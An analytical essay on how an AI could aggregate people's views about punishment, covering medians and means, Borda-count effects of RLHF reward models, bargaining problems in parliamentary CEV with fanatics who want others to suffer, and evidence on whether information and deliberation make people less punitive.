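The median would stay at 2 whatever those four people said. That protects it against exaggeration, but it also makes it insensitive to much sincere opinion. If all 30 people who want five years or more came to favour execution, the median would still be 2. A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops the most extreme answers at each end before averaging. Dropping five answers from each end here gives 2.1 years, but only because it excludes all four people who want 40.

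The last two rules count societies equally, so each member of C has six times as much influence as a member of A. The median of society medians is 5 years because both B and C have that median, although only 30 of the 100 people want a sentence that long. In the mean of society means, the four people who want 40 years account for 68% of the total. Counting societies equally could instead have made the sentence shorter if the smallest society had been the most lenient.

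### Why the median wins every pairwise vote

A democratic argument for the median is that it would win a majority vote against each alternative. Suppose each person has one favourite term and likes other terms less the further they are from it, whether longer or shorter (single-peaked preferences). If the hundred people voted on two terms at a time, the median of 2 years would beat 0 by 60 votes to 40, 5 by 70 to 30, and 40 by 96 to 4.

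The same reasoning works for any set of single-peaked preferences. If people vote between the median and a shorter term, everyone whose favourite is the median or longer will choose the median. If the alternative is longer, everyone whose favourite is the median or shorter will choose the median. Each of these groups includes at least half of the people by definition, so developers who used the median could tell critics that no other term would defeat it in a majority vote.

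But some people's preferences about prison have more than one peak. Someone who thinks that short sentences only introduce burglars to other criminals might want five years, settle for none, and consider two years the worst choice. If enough people think this way, there may be no term that beats all the others. Penalties also differ in more than length, so the argument for the median can fail even when everyone's views are ordinary.

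### Three questions about one suspect

Suppose the evidence suggests an 85% chance that a suspect committed a burglary. Three voters must decide how certain a court should be before it convicts, what kind of penalty burglars should get, and how heavy it should be.

| Voter | Certainty needed | Kind of penalty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | Prison | Light |
| Paul | 80% | Fine | Heavy |
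| Ines | 95% | Prison | Heavy |
| Majority on each question | 80% | Prison | Heavy |

Voting on each question separately gives the suspect a long prison sentence, which all three voters oppose. Ruth would give him a short term, Paul would fine him, and Ines would acquit him. Ines accepts long sentences partly because her strict standard of proof would spare most innocent people from them. Separate votes count her support for long sentences even though the other two outvote her on the standard of proof. Taking the median on each question gives the same result.

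The voters could instead choose among whole outcomes: a short prison term, a heavy fine or an acquittal. Suppose they rank them as follows.

- Ruth prefers the short term, then the fine, then acquittal.
- Paul prefers the fine, then acquittal, then the short term, because he thinks prison makes burglars worse.
- Ines prefers acquittal, then the short term, then the fine, because she thinks convicted burglars belong in prison.

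Ruth and Ines prefer the short prison term to the fine. Ruth and Paul prefer the fine to acquittal. But Paul and Ines prefer acquittal to the short term, so every outcome loses to another by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it lets whoever sets the order of the votes decide the outcome. If the AI compares the short term with the fine and then compares the winner with acquittal, it acquits the suspect. If it starts with the fine and acquittal, it sends him to prison, and if it starts with acquittal and the short term, it fines him.

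Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, prove that many well-known voting rules choose the same winner when preferences satisfy certain conditions. They argue that this would help a designer justify an AI's decisions by appealing to the merits of all those rules at once. The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the Moral Machine data also benefited from such agreement among rules.

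However, one of those conditions is that majority preferences form a consistent ranking, and those of Ruth, Paul and Ines do not. Fioravanti and colleagues focus on statistical models in which a voter's value for each option varies independently of their value for the others. Such models describe views on sentencing poorly, because someone who likes a five-year term will usually like a four-year term too. A designer who fitted such a model to people's answers could remove the cycles, but the voting rules would then agree because of the model's assumptions, and might still disagree when applied to the original answers.

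### What a reward model does with pooled comparisons

Developers who use RLHF normally train a reward model on all the raters' comparisons together, rather than choosing between a mean and a median. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method implicitly applies a voting rule, ranking options by their Borda count. Here, an option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against each of the others.

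The reward model gives each option a score and uses the formula set out by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to predict how often that option will beat each of the others. Training adjusts the scores until each option's total predicted wins roughly match its actual total. Options with higher scores have more predicted wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by average share of wins. Training doesn't take into account which rater made which choice.

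Suppose the hundred people in the invented example compare sentences of 0, 2, 5 and 40 years in pairs, and each person picks the one closer to their own answer. The table shows the percentage who prefer the sentence on the left to the one at the top.

| | 0 years | 2 years | 5 years | 40 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | | 40 | 70 | 96 | 69 |
| 2 years | 60 | | 70 | 96 | 75 |
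| 5 years | 30 | 30 | | 96 | 52 |
| 40 years | 4 | 4 | 4 | | 4 |

The two-year sentence has the highest average, so the AI would learn to recommend it, which is also what it would recommend if it used the median. The four people whose answers made up nearly half of the total used to calculate the mean now have little influence, because they make 4% of the choices and would make the same choices if they wanted 400 years instead of 40.

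Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals the average of its percentile positions in each person's ranking of all the options. Someone can rank an option first, but can't raise its score further by preferring it more strongly. Borda count therefore tends to give extreme preferences less weight than averaging people's values would. This makes it harder for a small punitive minority to impose a very harsh penalty. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

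The same feature can harm a minority with a lot to lose. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that reading about the grant leaves each high-income user, 80% of the total, one unit worse off and each of the others 50 units better off. Mentioning it benefits users by 9.2 units on average, but they prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

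In decisions about punishment, the minority with a lot to lose includes the people who might be punished. If 80% of raters slightly prefer a harsh answer and the other 20% fear that they or their sons would serve the sentence, the reward model is trained only on an 80–20 split. The split would be the same if the 20% were vengeful people demanding something even harsher. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover people's average strength of preference from comparisons alone, however many are collected.

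The result also depends on which options the raters see. If they also saw sentences of 6, 6½, 7 and 7½ years, and compared every pair equally often, the AI would recommend five years instead of two. None of the new sentences is a favourite of any of the hundred people, but five years beats each of them by 96 to 4, while two years beats them by only 70 to 30. The average for five years would therefore rise to 77%, and the average for two years would fall to 72%. Nobody would have changed their mind, and two years would still win every pairwise vote. If a language model happened to write many answers suggesting six or seven years, the raters' comparisons could move its recommendation from two years to five.

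Raters can exploit the rule too. Suppose the only options are the original four sentences, and the 40 people who want no prison falsely claim that they prefer five years to two. The average for two years falls to 62%, and the average for five rises to 65%. No prison stays at 69% and wins. The trick is risky because five years, which these people like less than two, is now only about four points behind.

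As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in estimated value when both kinds of judgment were combined, compared with 89% and 77% when each kind was used separately. The method therefore detected that the combined data mixed different standards, although nobody had labelled them. A developer could use it to find the penalties that raters disagree about most, and then ask those raters for their reasons.

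### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about numbers

Taking a mean also assumes that people use numbers in the same way, but someone who says 40 years may not be eight times as punitive as someone who says 5. The best-known evidence comes from research on punitive damages, which American courts can order a wrongdoer to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) found that people substantially agreed about how outrageous a company's behaviour was and how severely to punish it, but agreed much less about how much it should pay.

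*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a less technical account of the same study, describes the method. The researchers recruited 899 voters in Travis County, Texas, and gave each of them ten short cases in which a customer had sued a firm over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both from 0 to 6. A third group chose a sum in dollars. There were 28 versions of the cases, counting variations in the size of the firm and the harm to the customer.

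The researchers then simulated a jury for each case by drawing 12 answers at random and taking the median. They repeated this with new juries and measured how well the two sets of verdicts matched. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment ratings, but only 0.42 for dollar awards. In the case people wanted to punish most severely, 95% of the simulated awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

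Sunstein and colleagues explain this with an idea from experiments on perception. If people rate the loudness of sounds on a scale with no upper limit and no reference point, one person may call a sound 200 and another 10. When they hear a louder sound, the first may say 500 and the second 25. They agree that it is two and a half times as loud, but each started from an arbitrary number. Jurors who have to turn their outrage into dollars are in a similar position.

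The study mentions prison terms as another scale on which people can express outrage. In the invented example, the four people who want 40 years for a burglar might want 80 for a robber, while others might want 5 years for the burglar and 10 for the robber. Both groups would consider robbery twice as serious. If the four come from a place where sentences are long, the mean mostly reflects how people there use numbers. But they may also really want the burglar to serve 40 years. Everyone knows how long a year is, and nobody can serve more than a lifetime, so answers in years are probably less erratic than answers in dollars. The researchers didn't test this.

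Asking more people solves part of the problem. With simulated juries of 30 people instead of 12, the correlation for dollars rose from 0.42 to 0.80, so an AI that drew on millions of answers would be little affected by random differences between individuals. Sunstein and colleagues also report that using means instead of medians made the dollar awards less predictable, which is another reason to prefer medians. But if people in one society habitually use larger numbers than people in another, asking more people will only measure that difference more precisely. The Texan study's demographic groups ranked the cases almost identically, but they all lived in one county, so the study can't show how large the differences between societies are.

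The study proposes asking jurors for a rating and converting it into dollars with a formula based on a large sample of the population. For the typical case, the result was less than half as far from the whole sample's median award as when 12 people were asked for a sum directly. A designer could do the same with prison sentences by asking people to rate how severely to punish the burglar and converting the ratings into years.

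Within one society, that may work well. Across several, people could agree on a rating of 4 out of 6 but disagree about what it means, because a prison term that one society regards as extremely severe may seem lenient in another. The AI would need a separate conversion for each society or a common one, and for a common one the designer would again have to choose between means, medians and different weights for societies. The right conversion may also depend on the offender. Participants rated large and medium-sized firms as deserving equally severe punishment, but awarded an average of about $1 million against large firms and $526,000 against medium-sized ones. They presumably thought that a richer company had to lose more money to be punished equally.

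The study's results call for caution because participants read brief descriptions instead of sitting through trials. The cases also all concerned injured customers, and people might agree less about crimes that divide them politically. Exxon paid for the research and, like any large company, had an interest in how courts set punitive damages. But Sunstein and colleagues cite experiments by Saks and colleagues in which awards for pain and suffering varied much less once people saw typical awards for similar injuries. This supports the explanation that awards varied because people lacked a reference point.

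Letting people talk until they agree also changes the penalty. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later study in which about 3,000 people gave their own judgments and then reached verdicts in groups of six. Compared with their median member's first judgment, groups usually made severe punishments more severe and mild ones milder. Dollar awards generally rose, and in 27% of cases the group awarded at least as much as its most punitive member had wanted beforehand. For a man who nearly drowned because of a badly built yacht, the median award was $450,000 before discussion and $1 million after it. An AI that copied these groups' verdicts would often impose larger penalties than one that took the median of their members' first answers.

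### Endless punishment by population and by country

The choice between weighting people equally and weighting countries equally also arises with real data. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey in which between about a tenth and a quarter of people in six countries consistently agreed that we should create hell if it doesn't exist. The table shows how much each country would count under the two weightings. The populations are United Nations estimates for 2025, listed in *Projections by countries* by INED, the French institute for demographic research.

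| Country | Population (millions) | Weight by population | Weight by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,416 | 64% | 17% |
| United States | 347 | 16% | 17% |
| Pakistan | 255 | 12% | 17% |
| Turkey | 88 | 4% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 3% | 17% |
| Saudi Arabia | 35 | 2% | 17% |

The survey's main results are ranges for two groups of countries, so the combined results are ranges too.

| Statement | Weighted by population | Weighted by country |
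|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 17–22% | 15–20% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 16–20% | 14–18% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 13–19% | 12–17% |

Weighting by population raises the figures by one to three percentage points because China is in the more punitive group. The choice of weighting matters much less here than it did for the burglar, where counting societies equally more than doubled the mean. The Chinese figures, about 16–19% across the statements, also seem to be at the bottom of that group's ranges. If 19% of Chinese respondents consistently wanted to create hell, weighting by population gives about 17%, and weighting by country gives between 15% and 18%.

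The choice of weighting has a bigger effect on how much the result depends on the Chinese sample. If the Chinese figure were wrong by ten points, the result weighted by population would be wrong by more than six points, and the result weighted by country by less than two. If the Chinese and British samples were the same size, weighting by population would make each Chinese participant count as much as 20 British ones, which is a lot of weight to give even a much better sample than this one.

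Multiplying 17% by the six countries' 2.2 billion inhabitants would not show that about 380 million people want to create hell. Population weights correct for the size of each country, but they don't make the people who answered an online survey representative of everyone else. The UN totals also include children, whom the survey left out.

The result is even weaker evidence about humanity as a whole, since the six countries contain only 27% of the world's people. The survey left out India, the most populous country, and all of sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. If it had included India, that country would have received 40% of the weight. The population-weighted result for creating hell would then have been about 12% if 5% of Indians met the strict measure, or about 24% if 35% did.

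Population weights also change over time. According to INED, by 2100 China's population will fall to 633 million and Pakistan's will double to 511 million. If people in all six countries still gave the same answers, support for creating hell would fall from 17–22% to 14–19% because Pakistan, which is in the less punitive group, would count for more. An AI that updated its weights would therefore become slightly more lenient.

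For this survey, the choice between a mean, a median and a plurality could matter far more than the choice of population or country. When asked how long the most evil people should suffer, 32–43% of participants in China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey chose "Forever". Since there were 11 options, that may well have been the most common answer, in which case plurality would select endless pain even though most people chose something less. The median would not select it in any of the six countries, because fewer than half of the participants in each chose it. The mean would be infinite if even one person chose "Forever", unless the designers replaced that answer with a finite number of years, which would then largely determine the result.

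## Minorities who want others to suffer: bargaining rules and their baselines

Means, medians and votes combine people's answers as given. Bargaining lets people concede questions that hardly matter to them in return for support on ones that do. This usually helps minorities, but in one version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), it could also give great power to a small group who sincerely want everyone else to suffer.

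### A delegate for every person

The idea began as advice for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Moral uncertainty* (2009), and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote.

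In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira thinks it 40% likely that only human welfare matters, and on that view she should order the pork pie. Her other three views forbid the pie but disagree about what to order instead, so the pie could win a simple vote. If the delegates can bargain, those who favour the pie might give it up in return for votes on something else, since they have little at stake in one dinner. Newberry and Ord also suggest that an option with 30% of the votes should have a 30% chance of winning. A majority then has a reason to bargain with minorities, because it can't simply outvote them.

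Arbital applied the parliament to CEV, with delegates representing extrapolated people instead of theories. People could then concentrate their limited influence on what they cared about most. A small group strongly opposed to hurting animals could protect them, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting them.

In this parliamentary CEV, the delegates negotiate as if failing to agree would leave every decision to one of them, chosen at random. A negotiation's baseline is what the parties expect to happen if talks fail, and this one is called the random-dictator baseline.

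### What a 1% chance of hell does to the bargain

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals a powerful AI should have, noticed that this baseline favours people who want to hurt others. In 2023 Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note on Arbital, with some illustrative numbers. Suppose that the best possible future is worth +1 to an ordinary person, a future in which nothing happens is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. If 1% of people want hell for everyone else, the random draw is worth

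0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so an ordinary person's delegate would accept a deal worth nothing to avoid it. Yudkowsky concludes that the 1% could "steal the entire future".

The −100 means that an ordinary person would take nothing rather than gamble on the best future if the chance of hell were above 1 in 101. It doesn't compare one person's feelings with another's, so a designer can't solve the problem by putting everyone's preferences on the same scale.

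Ordinary people would accept this terrible deal, but they might get a better one. Suppose there are 99 ordinary people and one fanatic, who values hell for the others at 1, control of all the world's resources at 0.5, and anything else at 0. The random draw is worth 0.01 to him, so he would gain from any deal that gave him more than 2% of the resources. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for choosing among such deals, maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. The table assumes that half the resources are worth half as much as all.

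| If talks fail | Baseline for an ordinary person | Most they would let the fanatic take | What he gets under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random delegate decides, and hell is worth −10 | 0.89 | 11% | 2% |
| A random delegate decides, and hell is worth −100 | −0.01 | 100% | 3% |
| A random delegate decides, and hell is worth −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing happens | 0 | Almost 100% | 1% |

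With Yudkowsky's numbers, the fanatic could take everything if he bargained hard enough, but Nash's rule would give him 3%. If hell were a hundred times worse, even Nash's rule would give him everything. If nothing happens when talks fail, it no longer matters how bad hell is, and he gets 1%, in line with his share of the population. The others might still concede nearly everything to a stubborn fanatic, but they would never accept a deal that left them worse off than having no deal.

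Yudkowsky called the objection more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The parliamentary version had been on Arbital since 2016.

### Greater and lesser punishments

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) presents a thought experiment about fanatics who want suffering instead of resources. They regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible, but they would give up a small chance of this maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates fear the maximum punishment so much that they agree to vote for the lesser one.

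The lesser punishment can still be horrific. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10<sup>15</sup> minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10<sup>15</sup> subjective years. The heretics accept this if the AI could devise something far worse. In the table's third case, they would accept a guaranteed punishment worth −99 to escape a 1% chance of one worth −10,000. A group can therefore extract more in bargaining if it sincerely wants to inflict worse harm.

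The heretics' fear is also misplaced. The delegates act as if a random draw will decide the outcome, but the AI never makes the draw, so the heretics suffer the lesser punishment to avoid a risk that doesn't exist.

The other 99% could not remove the threat by forming a coalition and refusing to negotiate. That would work against people who were bluffing, but the fanatics want hell, so they would vote for it if talks failed, and no coalition could take away their assumed 1% chance. The fanatics could also form coalitions of their own. Cederborg describes a variant in which half the heretics are willing to convert, and the fanatics agree to spare them in return for their votes to punish the other half.

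Majority rule would remove the fanatics' leverage. But as Cederborg points out, any majority that votes together, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

### Who decides which preferences about Steve count

Cederborg thinks changing the baseline would not fix a deeper problem. His example is Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the project. An AI that does what humanity wants will adopt preferences about Steve, including whether to help or hurt him. Billions of other people shape those preferences, so Steve has no real influence over them. Cederborg concludes that Steve has no reason to expect the AI to want to help rather than hurt him.

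Cederborg (2025) argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that humanity doesn't want anything until someone chooses a rule for resolving disagreements, and that different rules produce groups with completely different wishes. Whether humanity as a whole would want Steve hurt therefore depends on the rule. Unlike an individual, humanity can't object that an AI has misunderstood it, because it has no will apart from that rule. Cederborg also doesn't think that a Last Judge with the power to switch the AI off would make a bad goal safe to aim for, since that safeguard could fail too.

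This argument overstates how little Steve knows. Most people probably wish strangers no harm, which would count in his favour under many rules. The argument is stronger for someone whom many people want to punish. Visitors to the Moral Machine, for instance, were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

Cederborg proposes requiring that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. In one version, the AI ignores any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or the person would approve of the AI taking it into account. In the parliament, the fanatics' wish for hell would no longer count, and they would have nothing to threaten the heretics with. Cederborg considers such influence necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

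Under this version, if the householder wants the burglar to go to prison and he doesn't approve, the AI has to ignore her wish unless she thinks prison would be good for him. It also has to ignore everyone else's wish to see him punished, even with a small fine. Applied to ordinary criminal justice, the requirement would give every offender a veto and end punishment.

Cederborg's requirement would still allow some of what people want from punishment. The householder's wish not to be burgled again is about her own home, so the AI could act on it by improving her locks, or perhaps by restraining the burglar. In a comment on *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Cederborg explains that the requirement covers the preferences an AI adopts, not the outcomes it brings about. It would therefore exclude retribution but might allow incapacitation, and even deterrence. This makes the requirement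 more workable, but it protects Steve less than it first appears to, because the AI could still hurt him to keep other people safe.

The exception for wellbeing can also be abused. For example, an inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save a heretic's soul. Cederborg thinks almost any common-sense reading of his rule would stop the fanatics, but he accepts there will be many borderline cases.

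A designer could try to keep ordinary punishment by asking what Steve would approve of if he didn't know whether he would be the burglar or the householder. He might well accept prison for burglars, but he would be very unlikely to accept hell for heretics. The actual burglar would then lose his veto, though, and the designer would have to judge what the burglar would have agreed to.

### When everyone has to be better off

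Another way to protect Steve is to allow only changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off, which economists call Pareto improvements. *A list of core AI safety problems*, by the AI researcher Davidad, proposed Nash bargaining from a random-dictator baseline. When Cederborg objected, Davidad explained that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Hell for heretics would make the heretics worse off, so no dictator could choose it.

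Cederborg replied that there might be no options left to choose from. Suppose Gregg believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish Dave, and that an AI that neglects this duty is worse than no AI. Dave would prefer no AI to one that punished him. Any AI, even one that cures every disease, would therefore be worse than no AI by Gregg's standards or by Dave's.

Gregg might accept an AI that left Dave alone if he got enough in return. In one example from the debate over Cederborg's argument, a fanatic dislikes each cake a heretic receives as much as he enjoys one of his own. If nine heretics get one cake each and the fanatic gets eleven, everyone gains, and the fanatic's net gain is worth two cakes (11 − 9). Cederborg accepts that some fanatics would accept such a trade, but a single person who refuses to trade is enough to block every option.

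Ignoring preferences for other people to do badly wouldn't solve this either. Cederborg imagines two people who wish nobody harm but disagree about the stones of a ruined Egyptian temple. Intef thinks a powerful AI must use them to rebuild an older temple, and Ahmose thinks it must use them to rebuild a newer one. If each would rather have no AI than one that gets this wrong, they block every option, just as Gregg and Dave do.

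An AI that needed unanimous agreement would probably end up doing nothing. Inaction is far better than hell, but existing injustices would continue, and somebody else might build an AI with fewer moral constraints. The designers could exclude people like Gregg from the count, but they would then have to decide whose objections matter.

### Whether such people are too rare or would change their minds

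Perhaps hardly anyone sincerely wants others to suffer this much. If only one person in a million did, the random draw would have negative value for an ordinary person only if hell were about a million times as bad as the best future is good. Future minds might also be able to feel happiness as intensely as suffering, so hell might be only as bad as the best future is good. If the best future were worth 1 and hell −1, the draw would be worth 0.98 even if 1% of people were fanatics, and the fanatics would have little bargaining power.

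The survey on endless punishment gives some reason to take the 1% figure seriously. Even if only one in ten of the participants who consistently said they would create a system of endless pain meant it, they would make up roughly 1% or more of participants in every country. Under a rule that requires everyone to be better off, even one person like Gregg, who wants others to suffer, can affect the outcome.

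The fanatics might also give up their wish on reflection. Someone who wants heretics punished because of a mistaken belief about God might stop wanting it once he learned the truth. Cederborg answers that the wish doesn't always depend on a factual belief. Many people would condemn a witness who could safely have reported a serious crime and chose not to. Someone could condemn a merciful AI just as directly, and learning more facts might not change that. Some people would change their minds, but a rule that needs everyone's agreement would be safe from the fanatics only if all of them did.

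Cederborg thinks a method of extrapolation that made every fanatic merciful would rewrite their morality in ways they would find horrific, and that applying it to everyone could have unforeseen effects. He would rather extrapolate the fanatics honestly and give Dave a say over which of their preferences about him the AI adopts.

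## Whether information and reflection make people less punitive

Proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. They appeal partly because of the hope that cruel wishes come mostly from ignorance, haste or anger, so that better-informed people would drop them and fanatics who want others to suffer might become too few to matter. Experiments can't give people complete knowledge or unlimited time, but researchers have given them facts about punishment, details of particular offenders, discussion with others and extra time to think. Facts and details often make people somewhat less punitive, discussion can make them more or less so, and extra time alone seems to have little effect.

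### Facts about the death penalty

In 1972 the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall claimed that most people knew little about the death penalty, that fully informed people would find it "shocking, unjust and unacceptable", and that information would hardly affect anyone who supported it as retribution. Researchers have tested these claims ever since, often on American students.

Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, found at least qualified support for all three. Their participants generally knew little at the start, and new knowledge had little effect on support based on retribution. *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* reports that knowledge was associated with greater opposition among 122 people, but its data came from an instructor who taught classes on the subject. Students who choose such a class may be unusually open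 to persuasion, and may also guess what their teacher hopes to hear.

Evidence on retributivists is mixed. In one comparison of students before and after a course, retributivists changed their minds as readily as anyone else. *Executing the Innocent* reports that information about wrongful convictions reduced support for the death penalty among people at every level of initial support, many of them probably retributivists. This makes sense, because the effect of a fact should depend on why a person wants punishment. Whether executions deter murder has no bearing on what a retributivist thinks murderers deserve, but if she learns that courts sometimes condemn innocent people, the death penalty fails by her own standard because it punishes people who don't deserve it.

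Carlsmith and colleagues found that the Americans they tested chose sentences based on what offenders deserved and largely ignored how likely the police were to catch them. Learning facts about deterrence may therefore do little to change the sentences people choose. An AI that modeled these people as having perfect knowledge of crime statistics might predict that they would be just as punitive.

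The choice of facts matters too. When researchers gave 187 undergraduates one-sided material, either for or against the death penalty, opponents became less opposed while supporters did not change significantly, the reverse of what Marshall would have expected. Balanced evidence doesn't always reduce disagreement either. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed 48 students two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each found the study that favored their side more convincing and said they had become surer of their original view. However, people's own reports of how their views have changed are weaker evidence than answers collected before and after.

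### A weekend in Manchester

A deliberative poll asks a random sample of people the same questions before and after they have studied and discussed a subject. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first one, which was about crime. In April 1994, 301 British voters received a balanced briefing and spent a weekend in Manchester. They talked in small moderated groups for about five and a half hours and questioned experts and politicians for another five.

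Answers to 12 of the 16 questions about punishment shifted significantly, all in a less punitive direction. The table shows average agreement with five views, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More offenders should go to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Sentences should generally be stiffer | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| All murderers should get a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 |
| Prison life should be tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
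| Death is the most appropriate penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

Participants also became more concerned about convicting the innocent. The share who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%, Terry Kirby reported in *The Independent*, which helped run the poll. Hough and Park (2002) conclude from the same poll, in *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?*, that education can change attitudes to punishment.

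Participants in the poll became less keen on prison after hearing that it is expensive and may not work, but their support for the death penalty and for harsh prison conditions stayed the same. Perhaps they saw prison partly as a way to reduce crime but thought murderers deserve the death penalty, although the poll didn't include a question about their reasons.

Learning seems to explain part of the shift. Participants who answered all seven factual questions correctly at the end had moved about 7.5% of the scale further towards leniency than those who answered none correctly. But knowledge and the views of a person's group together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how far people moved. The poll also had no control group, so it is unclear how much opinion would have changed without the weekend.

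Participants became less punitive on average, but their views on punishment became more varied in 15 of the 20 small groups. This is a difficulty for CEV, which would act only where people's wishes converge. If further reflection had the same effect, an AI might find that people wanted milder sentences but agreed less about which ones.

### Written cases and filmed trials

Luskin and colleagues list eight other national deliberative polls, none of them about crime. But *Den nordiske retsbevidsthedsundersøgelse* (Balvig, Gunnlaugsson and colleagues, 2010), a Nordic study of the public's sense of justice, borrowed the idea and added details about individual offenders. It compared three ways of asking about punishment. Telephone interviewers asked general questions, and a postal survey asked people to sentence offenders described in less than a page. Focus groups of about ten people sentenced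 the same offenders on paper, then watched a filmed mock trial of one of them and discussed his punishment. Panels of judges estimated what the courts would do.

Three in four Danes wanted much harsher punishment for violence when asked by telephone. The table shows the percentage of Danes who expected or chose a sentence other than immediate prison for four first-time offenders. The judges said all four would go to prison.

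| Crime and usual prison term | Expected no prison | Chose no prison after reading | Chose no prison after film and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious street assault, 1 year | 63 | 48 | 58 |
| Rape, 1 year | 49 | 34 | 64 |
| Robbery, 1½ years | 39 | 32 | 72 |
| Drug smuggling, 2 to 2½ years | 33 | 40 | 69 |

Much of the demand for harsher sentences seems to rest on a mistake about current ones. Only 6% of Danes correctly expected the street attacker to get about a year in prison, and most thought he would avoid prison. More recently, Frøyland, Scharff Smith and colleagues (2022) found in *Rettsoppfatning i Norge* that Norwegians also wanted stricter sentences and underestimated existing ones. An AI that lengthened sentences because people call them too lenient could move them further from what those people would choose.

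The effect of the films is less certain. Only about 30 people saw each one, so chance alone could shift a figure such as 64% by about 17 percentage points, and the viewers were different people from those who answered the postal survey. Olaussen (2014) reports in *Concordance between Actual Level of Punishment and Punishments suggested by Lay People* that the 117 Norwegian participants mostly kept their original choices after the film and an hour's discussion. Olaussen (2021) adds in *Invalid test of the proximity hypothesis in the Scandinavian panel study* that the films encouraged leniency.

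Balvig and two co-authors replied in the Nordic Research Council of Criminology's *The public sense of justice in Scandinavia* that real legal professionals had played the judge and lawyers. They also pointed out that participants in Denmark, Iceland and Sweden chose prison less often after the film, and less often still after the discussion. Moderators could intervene more actively in those three countries than in Norway, which may explain some of the difference. The dispute is limited, because both sides accept that many people hesitate to use prison, as *Ikke kun strenghed* (2011) points out.

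Any experiment that gives people a fuller picture has the same problem, because someone has to choose which facts to show them. A film that followed the victim through months of surgery might have made viewers harsher. CEV avoids this problem in principle by giving people all the facts.

The Norwegian study also offers some evidence on whether having more time changes the sentences people choose. Focus group members had half an hour to sentence six offenders, while postal respondents could take up to three months and ask anyone for advice. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, which is some reason to doubt that the quick answers were just momentary anger. This doesn't show that long thought has no effect, because many postal respondents may have taken only a few minutes.

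### When discussion makes people harsher

Discussing a case doesn't necessarily make people more lenient. In a mock-jury study by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), deliberation usually pushed punishments towards the extremes, making severe ones harsher.

The Manchester groups showed no such pattern. Luskin and colleagues checked whether each group's average moved further from where the whole sample had started, on five topics including punishment. It did so in 51% of cases, about what chance would produce. On punishment, it did so in 12 of 20 groups (60%), which could easily be chance too.

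Mock jurors had to agree on a penalty for a particular wrongdoer, and a group that started out angry would probably hear mostly reasons for anger. The Manchester participants didn't have to agree on anything, moderators made sure they heard competing arguments, and experts gave them facts they lacked. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Still, if a designer has an AI simulate groups discussing a burglar's sentence, requiring each group to agree might by itself make the sentence harsher.

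### Opinion after abolition

People may also change their minds because the law has changed. Britain abolished the death penalty for murder in the 1960s, yet nearly thirty years later a large majority of the Manchester participants wanted it back. In the data McCarthy and Brunton-Smith analysed, about 40% of people in the UK supported the death penalty. The questions differed, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but opinion seems to have followed the law slowly, if at all.

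Support for the death penalty is lower on average in countries that have abolished it, but this doesn't show that abolition reduces support, because governments may also find it easier to abolish a penalty that fewer people want. A law can influence opinion directly only if people know about it. Danish politicians had spent almost two decades increasing penalties for violence, partly to send a clear signal, yet most Danes still expected the street attacker to avoid prison. People are more likely to notice the abolition of executions. Before the Manchester weekend began, 85% of participants knew that British courts could not sentence a murderer to death.

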